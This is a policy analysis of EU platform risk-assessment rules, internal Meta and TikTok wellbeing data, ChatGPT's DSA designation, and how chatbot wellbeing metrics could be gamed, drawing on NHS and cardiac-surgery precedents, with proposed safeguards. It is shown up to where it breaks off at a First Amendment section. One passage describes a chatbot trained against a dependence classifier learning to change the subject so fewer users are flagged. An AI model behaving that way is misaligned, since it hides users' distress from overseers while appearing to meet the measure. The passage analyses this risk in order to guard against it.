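Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest online platforms to assess whether they harm their users' mental wellbeing. Their published reports describe many safety features but contain very few figures on users' wellbeing, although Meta and TikTok had such figures internally. The clearest product change came in 2024, when TikTok withdrew a rewards programme after a regulator's threat and before any report was public. The same obligations will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

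### From a user count to a public report

The DSA's procedure has seven steps:

1. Online platforms and search engines, except the smallest companies, publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months (Article 24).
2. If a service reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission designates it as "very large" (Article 33). Stricter duties start four months later.
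3. At least once a year, the company assesses the systemic risks of its service, including serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing (Article 34). It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
4. The company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks (Article 35).
5. An independent auditor, whom the company pays, checks every year whether it has complied (Article 37).
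6. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study the risks (Article 40).
7. Within three months of receiving the audit, the company publishes it along with the risk assessment (Article 42). It can remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but the Commission gets the full version.

Companies can't leave mental wellbeing out of their risk assessments by deciding that it is immaterial, as they can in the EU's sustainability reporting, but they do write the assessments themselves. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the scheme as relying on "self-incrimination," because a platform that profits from engagement has to explain how its own product is bad for people.

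The procedure is also slow. The first companies had to assess their risks by August 2023, but the public couldn't read the results until late 2024, when the first audits also came out (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). A chatbot report with the same 15-month delay would mostly describe models the company had since replaced.

### What the published reports contain

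The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, reviewed three years of risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that each assessment ran to more than 100 pages but lacked the data to support its main claims. Later assessments had a clearer structure, but their content had not meaningfully improved. The review focused on fundamental rights, so it is only indirect evidence about wellbeing.

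*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) looked more closely at wellbeing in Meta's and TikTok's reports and reached a similar conclusion. TikTok's 2025 report had more statistics than the previous year's, but most were totals that readers could not interpret. For example, it said that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords. That is less than 3% of TikTok's well over 100 million EU users, which may be because few people need the filter or because few can find it.

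Meta's figures have a similar problem. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 6.8 million pieces of content under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and it found 98.9% of them before users reported them. That percentage covers only the content Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much Facebook missed.

TikTok's rating of its own risks shows how little readers can learn from a typical assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the part of TikTok's 2025 report on "Online Engagement Risks," which include extended use, social comparison and repeated exposure to similar videos. TikTok rated these risks Medium-High before its safety measures and Medium after them. It rated the category only as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the risk from extended use fell while the risk from repeated exposure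 stayed the same.

The evidence for the lower rating was also weak. TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main protection against repeated exposure is to spread out videos on the same theme, most of which break no rules. Even if TikTok removed every forbidden video, it could still show a lonely teenager 40 permitted videos about loneliness in one evening.

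Even when companies publish percentages, they don't always explain apparent conflicts between them. ECNL notes that TikTok reported over 98% accuracy for its automated moderation, yet in the first half of 2025 it reversed about 43% of the moderation decisions that users appealed. TikTok's risk assessment didn't explain the difference. Both figures could be correct, since people are more likely to appeal wrong decisions, and some of the appealed decisions may not have been automated.

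Redactions don't seem to be the main reason the reports are so uninformative. ECNL lists five overarching gaps, including missing metrics and unexplained ratings, and none of them is about redactions.

Audits haven't solved the problem either. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met its legal duties, which doesn't require measuring users' wellbeing again. An auditor could confirm that TikTok's staff followed a documented method to reach "Medium" without finding out how many 14-year-olds are on the app at 3 a.m. The Commission's audit rules provide for testing algorithms as well as reviewing documents. But ECNL still found the assessments short of evidence after two rounds of published audits, so auditors have apparently put little pressure on companies to support their claims with data.

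ECNL and Chapman and Steinberg published their reviews in early 2026, so they don't cover the reports due at the end of that year.

### What Meta and TikTok measured internally

Chapman and Steinberg compared the European reports with internal documents that emerged from US lawsuits. The table shows what they found about TikTok.

| Subject | In TikTok's 2025 report for the EU | In internal documents |
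|---|---|---|
| Use at night | Restrictions on notifications for minors; a wind-down feature | 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. |
| Screen-time tools | A description of the tools | About 1.5% of users had adopted screen-time breaks, and 0.7% to 1.8% sleep reminders |
| Heavy use | Extended use named as a possible source of harm | About 13% of American minors on TikTok used it for more than 3.5 hours a day |

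In experiments, TikTok had also found that its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. These results are much better evidence than a count of people who opened a settings page, and they would have helped the Commission judge whether the tools worked. TikTok's managers used such results partly to protect the business. They initially required that the tools reduce time on the app by no more than 5%, which is 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spends about four hours a day on TikTok.

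Meta had similar data. According to an internal Instagram presentation, 11.7% of American teenage users, or about 1.5 million people, showed at least one late-night sign of problematic use. Notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. The second figure is particularly useful because notifications are something Meta could change.

These documents are limited because most concern American users, many are undated, and they come largely from the plaintiffs' side. Meta says it hasn't had a full opportunity to present its evidence. Some of the figures also conflict. In one document, nearly 9 million American minors exceed 3.5 hours a day. In another, 10 million users exceed six hours, and Chapman and Steinberg presume that these are also American minors. The two figures can't describe the same group, since anyone who exceeds six hours also exceeds 3.5. TikTok described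 six hours as the 99th percentile, and 10 million is 1% of a billion, so the second figure probably covers users worldwide.

The documents show that the companies could measure night use, heavy use and the effect of their safety tools. The DSA requires them to assess risks but doesn't specify which figures to publish, and they mostly published descriptions rather than figures. A chatbot law with the same wording would probably produce similar reports.

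### Whether disclosure or enforcement changed TikTok

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Its rewards programme let adults earn points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok hadn't given the Commission a risk assessment before the launch. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

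Enforcement produced this change, since the first public risk reports were still seven months away. The duty to assess risks still mattered, because it allowed the Commission to act on a missing risk assessment without first proving that the rewards had made anyone dependent on the app. TikTok also had little to lose by giving up the programme, which was new and ran in only two countries.

TikTok's main feed is a harder test because the feed's design is central to TikTok's business. The Commission began investigating it in February 2024, again before any public report. Two years later, it preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use in its assessment,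 such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

Isola reports that TikTok recognised in its 2025 assessment that recommendations may contribute to extended use. For adults, however, TikTok attributed possible harm to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform," which emphasises users' behaviour over the platform's design. The Commission wants TikTok to change the design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

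TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). According to RTÉ, the company argues that there is no scientific consensus on the effects of screen time and that it lets users make their own choices. TikTok is right that hours of use alone don't show harm. But scientific uncertainty is a poor reason to leave night-time use out of a risk assessment, especially when the company already tracks it.

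The Commission has since made two more sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, one in July 2026 on the protection of minors and one in November on "rabbit holes," in which the feed keeps recommending videos about subjects such as sadness or body image to people who have watched similar ones. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* covers both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

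Two studies by Amnesty International had already documented how TikTok's feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that the November findings closely resemble Amnesty's. ECNL found that the platforms' reports didn't address Amnesty's research. Dittmer concludes that safer design will require binding rules.

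The Commission based its February findings on TikTok's risk reports, internal data, company documents and the company's answers to its questions. Public reports were useful because they gave outsiders such as Isola something to criticise, but the case depended on information that the public couldn't see and on the Commission's power to demand it.

### When a user count triggers duties

The 45 million threshold gives companies a reason to report fewer users. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, reported more than 83 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, and the Commission designated it a very large platform. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and the DSA's platform rules apply only to the other sellers' listings. The company argued that only about 31 million users should count, based on those sellers' share of sales.

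In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando. The company couldn't show which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' listings, so the Commission could count them all. Zalando said it would appeal.

The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's own count of its users. Pornhub reported 33 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, below the 45 million threshold for a very large online platform, but the Commission designated it as one that December.

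Also in September 2025, the court sided with Meta and TikTok in a dispute over the yearly supervision fee for very large services, which depends partly on their user numbers. It annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act, but left them in effect for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake.

A threshold for dependence would probably cause even more disputes, because dependent users are harder to identify than shoppers. Suppose a law required an outside investigation of any chatbot with more than 1 million dependent users, and a company's classifier found 1.2 million. The company would have a strong incentive to argue that 300,000 of them were writing fiction. Under the approach in the Zalando case, it would have to identify those users.

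### What ChatGPT's designation covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, physical and mental wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

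It isn't clear how far these duties extend beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, who are only some of its users there. Many conversations involve no web search. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but the Commission previously designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

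The DSA also requires companies to assess "related systems," and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI would have to consider someone who searches for information about suicide methods, but perhaps not someone who has confided in ChatGPT every night for a year. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress and emotional attachment came from users' conversations, so excluding the chat function could leave out the most relevant evidence.

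Even under the broad reading, no rule requires OpenAI to publish a prevalence estimate. But after the February findings against TikTok, OpenAI would be taking a risk if it only described its safety features. If the Commission can fault a company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, OpenAI would struggle to justify leaving out signs of emotional reliance that its classifiers already detect.

The public may have to wait until around April 2028 for the answer, if OpenAI's first report takes 15 months to appear, as the first platforms' reports did. Vetted researchers might get figures sooner. They could, for instance, request data on whether emotional reliance is more common among people who have used ChatGPT for over a year, though OpenAI could object that the data would reveal trade secrets. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI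 summaries take readers away from news sites.

The DSA's strictest duties, like the EU's sustainability rules, do not apply to small companion apps. An app with 2 million users in the EU would be exempt from the yearly risk assessment even if half of those users depended on the app.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace its main law on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban manipulative interfaces for companies of any size that deal with consumers online, including small companion apps. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries.

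The act would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. TikTok's internal figures support the objection. Very few users had adopted screen-time breaks, while 77% to 91% had daily limit reminders, which TikTok had turned on by default.

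The Commission dealt with emotional dependence in another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under the KIDS Act, AI companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the same duty would apply to general chatbots, and asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. To comply, companies would probably need some way to measure dependence in minors, even if they never had to publish the results.

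Before the Commission published its Digital Fairness proposal, Goutbeek (2026) had argued in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* for going further, with a duty of care for AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings and independent ratings of companion chatbots modelled on Europe's crash tests for cars. He expects enforcement of the existing rules to be nearly impossible without systematic monitoring of addictive and manipulative features. Such ratings would help parents compare products, including those from companies too small for the DSA's strictest rules, but they would assess a chatbot's design rather than how many people depend on it.

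Both proposals still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so companies are unlikely to have to follow it before 2028.

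## How the numbers could be gamed and what guards against it

A company could improve its published wellbeing figures without making any user better off. It could redefine a figure, change which users it counts, adjust its chatbot to improve the figure without reducing the harm, or stop collecting the data. Clear rules and audits can prevent most tricks with definitions and counting. They are less effective when a change to the chatbot leads users to stop mentioning their distress.

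The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. According to a University of Cambridge page, the original reason was that financial institutions can easily invent new types of assets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the point more generally: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*).

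Unintended classifier errors can move a figure in either direction, but gaming moves it only in the company's favor. A disclosure mandate might lead to less gaming than a law that fines companies for bad figures, because it doesn't have to set a target. But publication alone can create enough pressure to game the figures, as it did for heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania in the 1990s.

### Redefining the number

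England's public health service, the NHS, offers several examples of gaming. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave hospitals and other NHS organizations a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Chief executives whose organizations missed key targets could lose their jobs.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services classified fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%. The rules also left it unclear when the clock started, so a service that began timing when the ambulance set off would look faster than one that began when the phone rang. Some of these differences probably came from honest confusion, but they made the services' figures hard to compare.

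Other cases are harder to excuse. Hospitals had to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. A graph of the altered times spiked at eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline.

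A chatbot company could make its numbers look better by changing its definitions, without falsifying anything. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but that only 0.03% of messages did. If it had published the first figure one year and the second the next, a careless reader would have thought the problem had shrunk by four-fifths. A company could also raise its classifier's cutoff, or count people as dependent only if they showed signs in two separate weeks. Either change might reduce false alarms, so the company could defend it on those grounds.

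The obvious safeguard is to have someone outside the company define the metrics and to keep those definitions the same in every report. Fixed definitions wouldn't stop anyone from altering records, and detecting that takes an auditor with access to the raw data.

### Changing who is counted

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see things that statisticians can't, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by turning away patients who were sicker than they looked on paper.

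In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for about 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients and nearly a million elderly bypass patients.

Surgeons can usually choose whom to give a bypass, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers therefore followed all heart attack patients, so they could include people whom surgeons had turned away.

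After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%. Heart attack patients showed no such fall, so the change came from surgeons choosing healthier patients and not from a healthier population.

| Group | Change in New York and Pennsylvania, relative to other states |
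|---|---|
| Everyone who had a bypass | Deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point |
| Healthier heart attack patients | More bypasses; slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass surgery; readmissions for heart failure up by roughly 2 points, from 9.4%; repeat heart attacks up by about 0.5 points, from 5.5% |

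Dranove and colleagues found that hospital costs rose and sicker patients did worse under the report cards. Deaths among the sicker patients rose in one version of the analysis but showed no clear change in the other. Earlier studies of New York had concluded that the report cards saved lives, and looking only at the first row would lead to the same conclusion. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

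The report cards also did some good, because severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. The study covers at most the first four years, which may be too short for poor surgeons to improve or stop performing the operation. Research reviews have been more favorable to public reporting. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) says the reviews mostly find better outcomes, although the underlying studies vary too much for a firm conclusion. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest gains but also continued reluctance to treat high-risk patients.

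A chatbot company could behave like these surgeons by turning distressed users away. It might suspend people who repeatedly mention suicide, or have the chatbot give a helpline number and refuse to continue. Its share of users in crisis would fall the next quarter. Some of those people might call the helpline, but others would move to an app that doesn't look for signs of distress. Turning users away can also be the right decision, as it may have been when Character.AI barred minors, but the share of users in crisis can't by itself show whether the teenagers were better off afterwards.

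Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, instead of only those who have a particular operation for it. A chatbot law could similarly require companies to count everyone who was using the product when the quarter began, including people who later left or lost their accounts. It could also require companies to publish how many accounts they restricted after detecting distress.

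Another option is to leave the hardest cases out of the main figure. Leivaditis and colleagues report that some jurisdictions stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Doctors then became less reluctant to treat high-risk patients. A chatbot law could similarly exclude users whom a company was helping through a crisis, so that the company had no reason to abandon them. But the law would have to require a separate count of those users, or companies could use the exclusion to hide bad results.

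A company can also improve its figures by adding users who have no problems. If 1.2 million of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users show signs of dependence, the share is 0.15%. If the company then builds the chatbot into a phone keyboard and gains 200 million light users who show no signs, the share falls by a fifth, to 0.12%, even though the same 1.2 million people still show signs of dependence.

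This can happen without any intent to mislead. Since OpenAI published its estimates, ChatGPT has grown from about 800 million weekly users to more than 1.2 billion. If the number of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 1.2 million, their share of weekly users would have fallen by a third, to 0.10%.

NHS statistics have a similar weakness. In April 2026, emergency departments of all kinds dealt with 76.9% of patients within four hours, according to NHS Providers. The figure for major and specialist departments alone was 64.4%. The overall figure also includes centers for minor injuries, where people tend to wait less. If the NHS opened more of these centers, its overall performance would improve even if patients with serious conditions, such as a suspected stroke, waited just as long to see a doctor.

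Finally, a company can remove cases from the count. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) found that hospitals completed only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals in May 2025, yet the waiting list shrank slightly. Over the previous two years, hospitals had removed an average of about 245,000 cases a month without reporting them as complete. Some were duplicates or belonged to people who had already been treated, but the public data don't show how many were for people who still needed care. The government had also offered hospitals money to check their lists, which added to suspicions of gaming.

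*NHS* (Smyth, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, puts these removals at 3.18 million in 2025/26, about one in seven of all the cases that left the list. *Nearly one-fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* (Sky News, 2026) attributes nearly a fifth of the improvement to non-clinical activity. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in March 2026 that the statistics still met its standards but wanted the NHS to explain the removals more clearly.

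A chatbot company would have good reasons to remove cases too. Its staff might review the users the classifier flagged and take out duplicate accounts and false alarms. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from removing inconvenient cases. The safeguard is to require the company to publish how many flagged users it removed and why, and to let an auditor check a sample of the removals.

### Acting on the number instead of the harm

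A company could keep its definition, count everyone honestly and still improve its figure without helping anyone. The NHS's four-hour target for emergency departments is an example. The share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Hospitals also drafted in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring waits.

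Targets also drew attention away from patients they didn't cover. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients probably lost vision over two years as a result. Family doctors had to offer appointments within two working days, so many practices refused to book further ahead.

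Even so, the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that it shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes, although doctors also admitted more people to the hospital and treated them more intensively. It also reports a 14% reduction in mortality. The IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports a smaller effect on deaths within a year of the visit. The share of affected patients who died in that time fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The 14% figure presumably covers a shorter period.

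A metric can therefore be worth having even if people game it. But the four-hour target measured something close to what mattered, because very sick people usually benefit from faster treatment. The number of users a classifier flags is a much less direct measure of how those users are doing.

A company could easily inflate its count of crisis referrals by having its chatbot send a helpline message at every mention of sadness. Someone complaining about a rainy weekend would get the same message as someone planning suicide. Users would learn to ignore the message, including those who might one day need it. One safeguard would be to have clinicians read a sample of the conversations and publish the share of referrals that were warranted.

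Training a chatbot against the classifier would be harder to notice. Suppose a company wanted fewer dependent users, so during training it penalized any reply if the classifier flagged the user's next message. Training would then favor replies that tend to be followed by unflagged messages. The classifier would flag fewer people, whether those replies were good ones, such as encouraging a lonely person to call a friend, or just changed the subject whenever someone mentioned being lonely.

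This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. If managers tried five versions of a model and released the one with the lowest dependence figure, they could easily pick the one that was best at avoiding the topic, and they would probably believe they had chosen the healthiest version.

Companies could also easily adjust session lengths. If a law made them report how many users chat for more than three hours at a stretch, an app could suggest starting a new chat after two hours and 50 minutes. This would lower the reported number without reducing the time users spend chatting.

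When a reported dependence figure improves, outsiders can't tell from the figure alone what changed. Bevan and Hood identify a similar problem with NHS targets. Fewer users may be dependent, possibly while the company neglected a problem it doesn't report, such as eating disorders. Users may also be just as dependent but no longer mention it, or someone may have changed the records. To distinguish these possibilities, outsiders need a second source of evidence that the company hasn't trained its chatbot on, such as a survey or an auditor's own classifier.

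### Ceasing to measure or publish

The simplest way for a company to avoid publishing a bad number is to not collect the data. Meta has held back a report, closed a research tool and halted a study, though it disputes what the study showed.

In August 2021 Facebook (now Meta) published its first report on the most widely viewed posts on its platform in the United States, covering April to June. CJR's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) says the report appeared to be a response to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who had been tracking popular posts. Two days later, the Times revealed that Facebook had shelved an earlier report covering January to March.

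The most viewed link in the shelved report was a news story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nearly 54 million American users saw it, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021). The Times reported that executives had worried the report would make the company look bad. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said the company had wanted to make "key fixes to the system" first, but admitted it was "guilty of cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company." Facebook then released the report.

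The embarrassing result was also ambiguous, because the article was accurate and broke none of Facebook's rules. A company might sincerely worry that readers will misinterpret a number, but it is likely to worry most when the number is bad, so it shouldn't be the one to decide whether to publish. A law with fixed publication dates would have required Facebook to publish the result on schedule.

Outsiders could check some of Facebook's claims with CrowdTangle, a company-owned tool that showed how public posts spread. Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but only researchers who apply and are approved can use it. Chatbots have never had an equivalent, because the conversations are private. If an AI company stopped publishing figures on distress, journalists would have no comparable source of data.

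The closest precedent for wellbeing metrics is a 2020 Meta project code-named Mercury. Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to examine what happened when people stopped using Facebook, according to court filings by US school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Carrier Management (2025). The filings allege that Meta called off further work and didn't publish the findings.

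GDN Online's *US court alleges Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm* reports that the filings also allege Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies not disclosing what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. In a post that Fast Company quotes, Stone said the study only showed that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" when they stopped. He described it as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome the effect of people's expectations. They couldn't, and Legal Reader quotes him saying the study ended for that reason.

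Stone's objection is fair. Participants knew they had left Facebook, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. If Meta's researchers thought the pilot had failed, the statement to Congress may have been sincere. But a failed pilot is normally a reason to design a better study, and few organizations were better placed to do that. Meta could also have published the result with its limitations. So far the public has seen mainly the documents that the plaintiffs chose to quote, so it is too early to say which account is closer to the truth.

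A chatbot company might cancel a study of whether users become dependent on its product for respectable reasons. Smaller companies already do without basic data, such as the error rates that Nomi stopped recording. A law that required companies to report only what they already knew would discourage them further from collecting data, because any internal study could produce embarrassing findings that they would have to publish. The law therefore has to require companies to measure certain things as well as report them.

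### What the guards cost and what they miss

Keeping the definition and the denominator fixed is the easiest safeguard. A company could publish the number of affected people as well as the share, and the share among people who used the chatbot on at least five days that week. Adding 200 million users who came only once or twice a week would change neither the number affected nor the share among frequent users. The main drawback is that the first definition will contain mistakes, and keeping it fixed means keeping them. A definition that a regulator wrote for typed chats in 2027 might work badly for spoken ones in 2030. A fixed definition also wouldn't stop a company from turning distressed users away or training its chatbot to avoid talking about distress.

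Percentiles of use, like those Minnesota requires from social media platforms, cost almost nothing to report because companies already log the data. Adding light users also changes them less than it changes the share of users who are dependent. If a chatbot with 800 million users gained 200 million light ones, its share of dependent users would fall by 20%, but its new 99.9th percentile of time spent would equal its old 99.875th, which would usually be only slightly lower. A company could still make its heaviest users look more moderate by encouraging them to open a second account, and it could split one long session into several. Percentiles also measure only use, so a company could report excellent figures without reducing its users' distress.

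Publishing several metrics together makes it easier to notice when a company games one of them. If a company sent helpline messages to everyone who mentioned sadness, its referrals would rise sharply, but the share that clinicians judged warranted would drop. If it banned distressed users, its dependence figure would fall, but the number of restricted accounts would rise.

But combining the metrics into one score would lose this advantage. The NHS star ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, and Bevan and Hood point out that a three-star hospital could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. They cite a study of adult critical care that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its treatment. Separate metrics have drawbacks too. A company that must publish a dozen will put the most flattering one in its press release, and it can still neglect anything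 the dozen don't cover.

A duty to measure is the only one of these guards that directly addresses companies halting research. The law would specify the question, the minimum sample and the publication date, and the company would have to publish whatever it found. Without a minimum sample, a company could comply by surveying 100 people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

If companies had to publish every internal study, their researchers might stop asking awkward questions, and users would lose the improvements those studies would have led to. A law could instead require a few standard measurements and make companies register any large experiment on wellbeing with the regulator before it began. Staff could still explore ideas privately, and the regulator could ask why a registered experiment had ended early. However, a company could avoid registration by keeping its experiments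 just below the size threshold.

Auditors with access to raw data can catch much more, including altered records and cases that staff removed for no good reason. In 2002 Britain's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 NHS hospital trusts. It found errors in at least one measure at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Audits can also support a company's figures. In its final report, on 55 trusts, the commission concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends.

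Audits work better when companies can't prepare for them. Hospitals could bring in extra staff for the weeks that counted because they knew the dates in advance. Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the general procedure while keeping the details uncertain, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. Once a quarter had ended, an auditor could pick a random week of chatbot conversations from it to examine. The auditor could also run its own classifier, which the company had never seen and so couldn't train against.

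Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman to show why secrecy matters. Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statisticians later showed that monitoring death rates among doctors' patients would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his numbers below the threshold for raising an alarm if he had known what it was.

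They also favor in-person visits, partly because staff talk to inspectors. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that inspectors nearly always got a useful tip from an employee. An engineer at an AI company might similarly mention that the classifier's cutoff had changed in March. The auditor should answer to the regulator, because under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors paid by platforms have apparently put little pressure on those platforms to produce data.

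A thorough audit takes many hours of skilled labor. A more serious drawback is that strangers would read intimate conversations. The audit would still miss people who had stopped mentioning their distress, because it would cover only what they wrote.

Surveys by outsiders can reach those people. The University of Southern California runs the Neely Social Media Index, which asks American adults about good and bad experiences on different platforms. Companies have no control over the questions or the sample. A similar survey could ask chatbot users whether they had lost sleep or seen less of their friends. A company could lower its dependence figure by making its chatbot change the subject whenever a user sounded lonely, but that would do little to change the answers to these questions.

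The NHS shows how a second source can help check official figures. In 2002–03, most hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in an independent survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The gap doesn't prove that hospitals cheated, because patients may have started counting when they walked in, before the official clock began. The survey figure also rose, which suggests that waits did get shorter, even if the official figures exaggerated how short they were.

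Outside surveys work poorly for rare problems and small apps. Suppose researchers surveyed 10,000 adults, half of whom used a particular chatbot. If 3% of its users had lost sleep because of it, about 150 people would say so, which is enough to follow a trend. If 0.15% were planning suicide, the survey would include only seven or eight of them, and some wouldn't admit it to a stranger. A companion app that 1% of adults used would have about 100 users in the whole sample. To find enough users, researchers would probably ask the company for help, and the company could then influence whom they found.

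## Free speech, privacy and legal exposure

A US state can probably make a chatbot company report how many crisis referrals it sends. It would have more trouble defending a law that made the company estimate how many users are "emotionally dependent," and it would probably lose in court if it made the company write about how its product harms people. Large companies can reduce the privacy risk by checking a sample of chats instead of all of them. Lawsuits are a harder problem because a company's own figures can help people sue it, which gives it a reason to measure as little as possible.

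### How courts review compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a company publish facts about its product therefore regulates speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use to review such laws:

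- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
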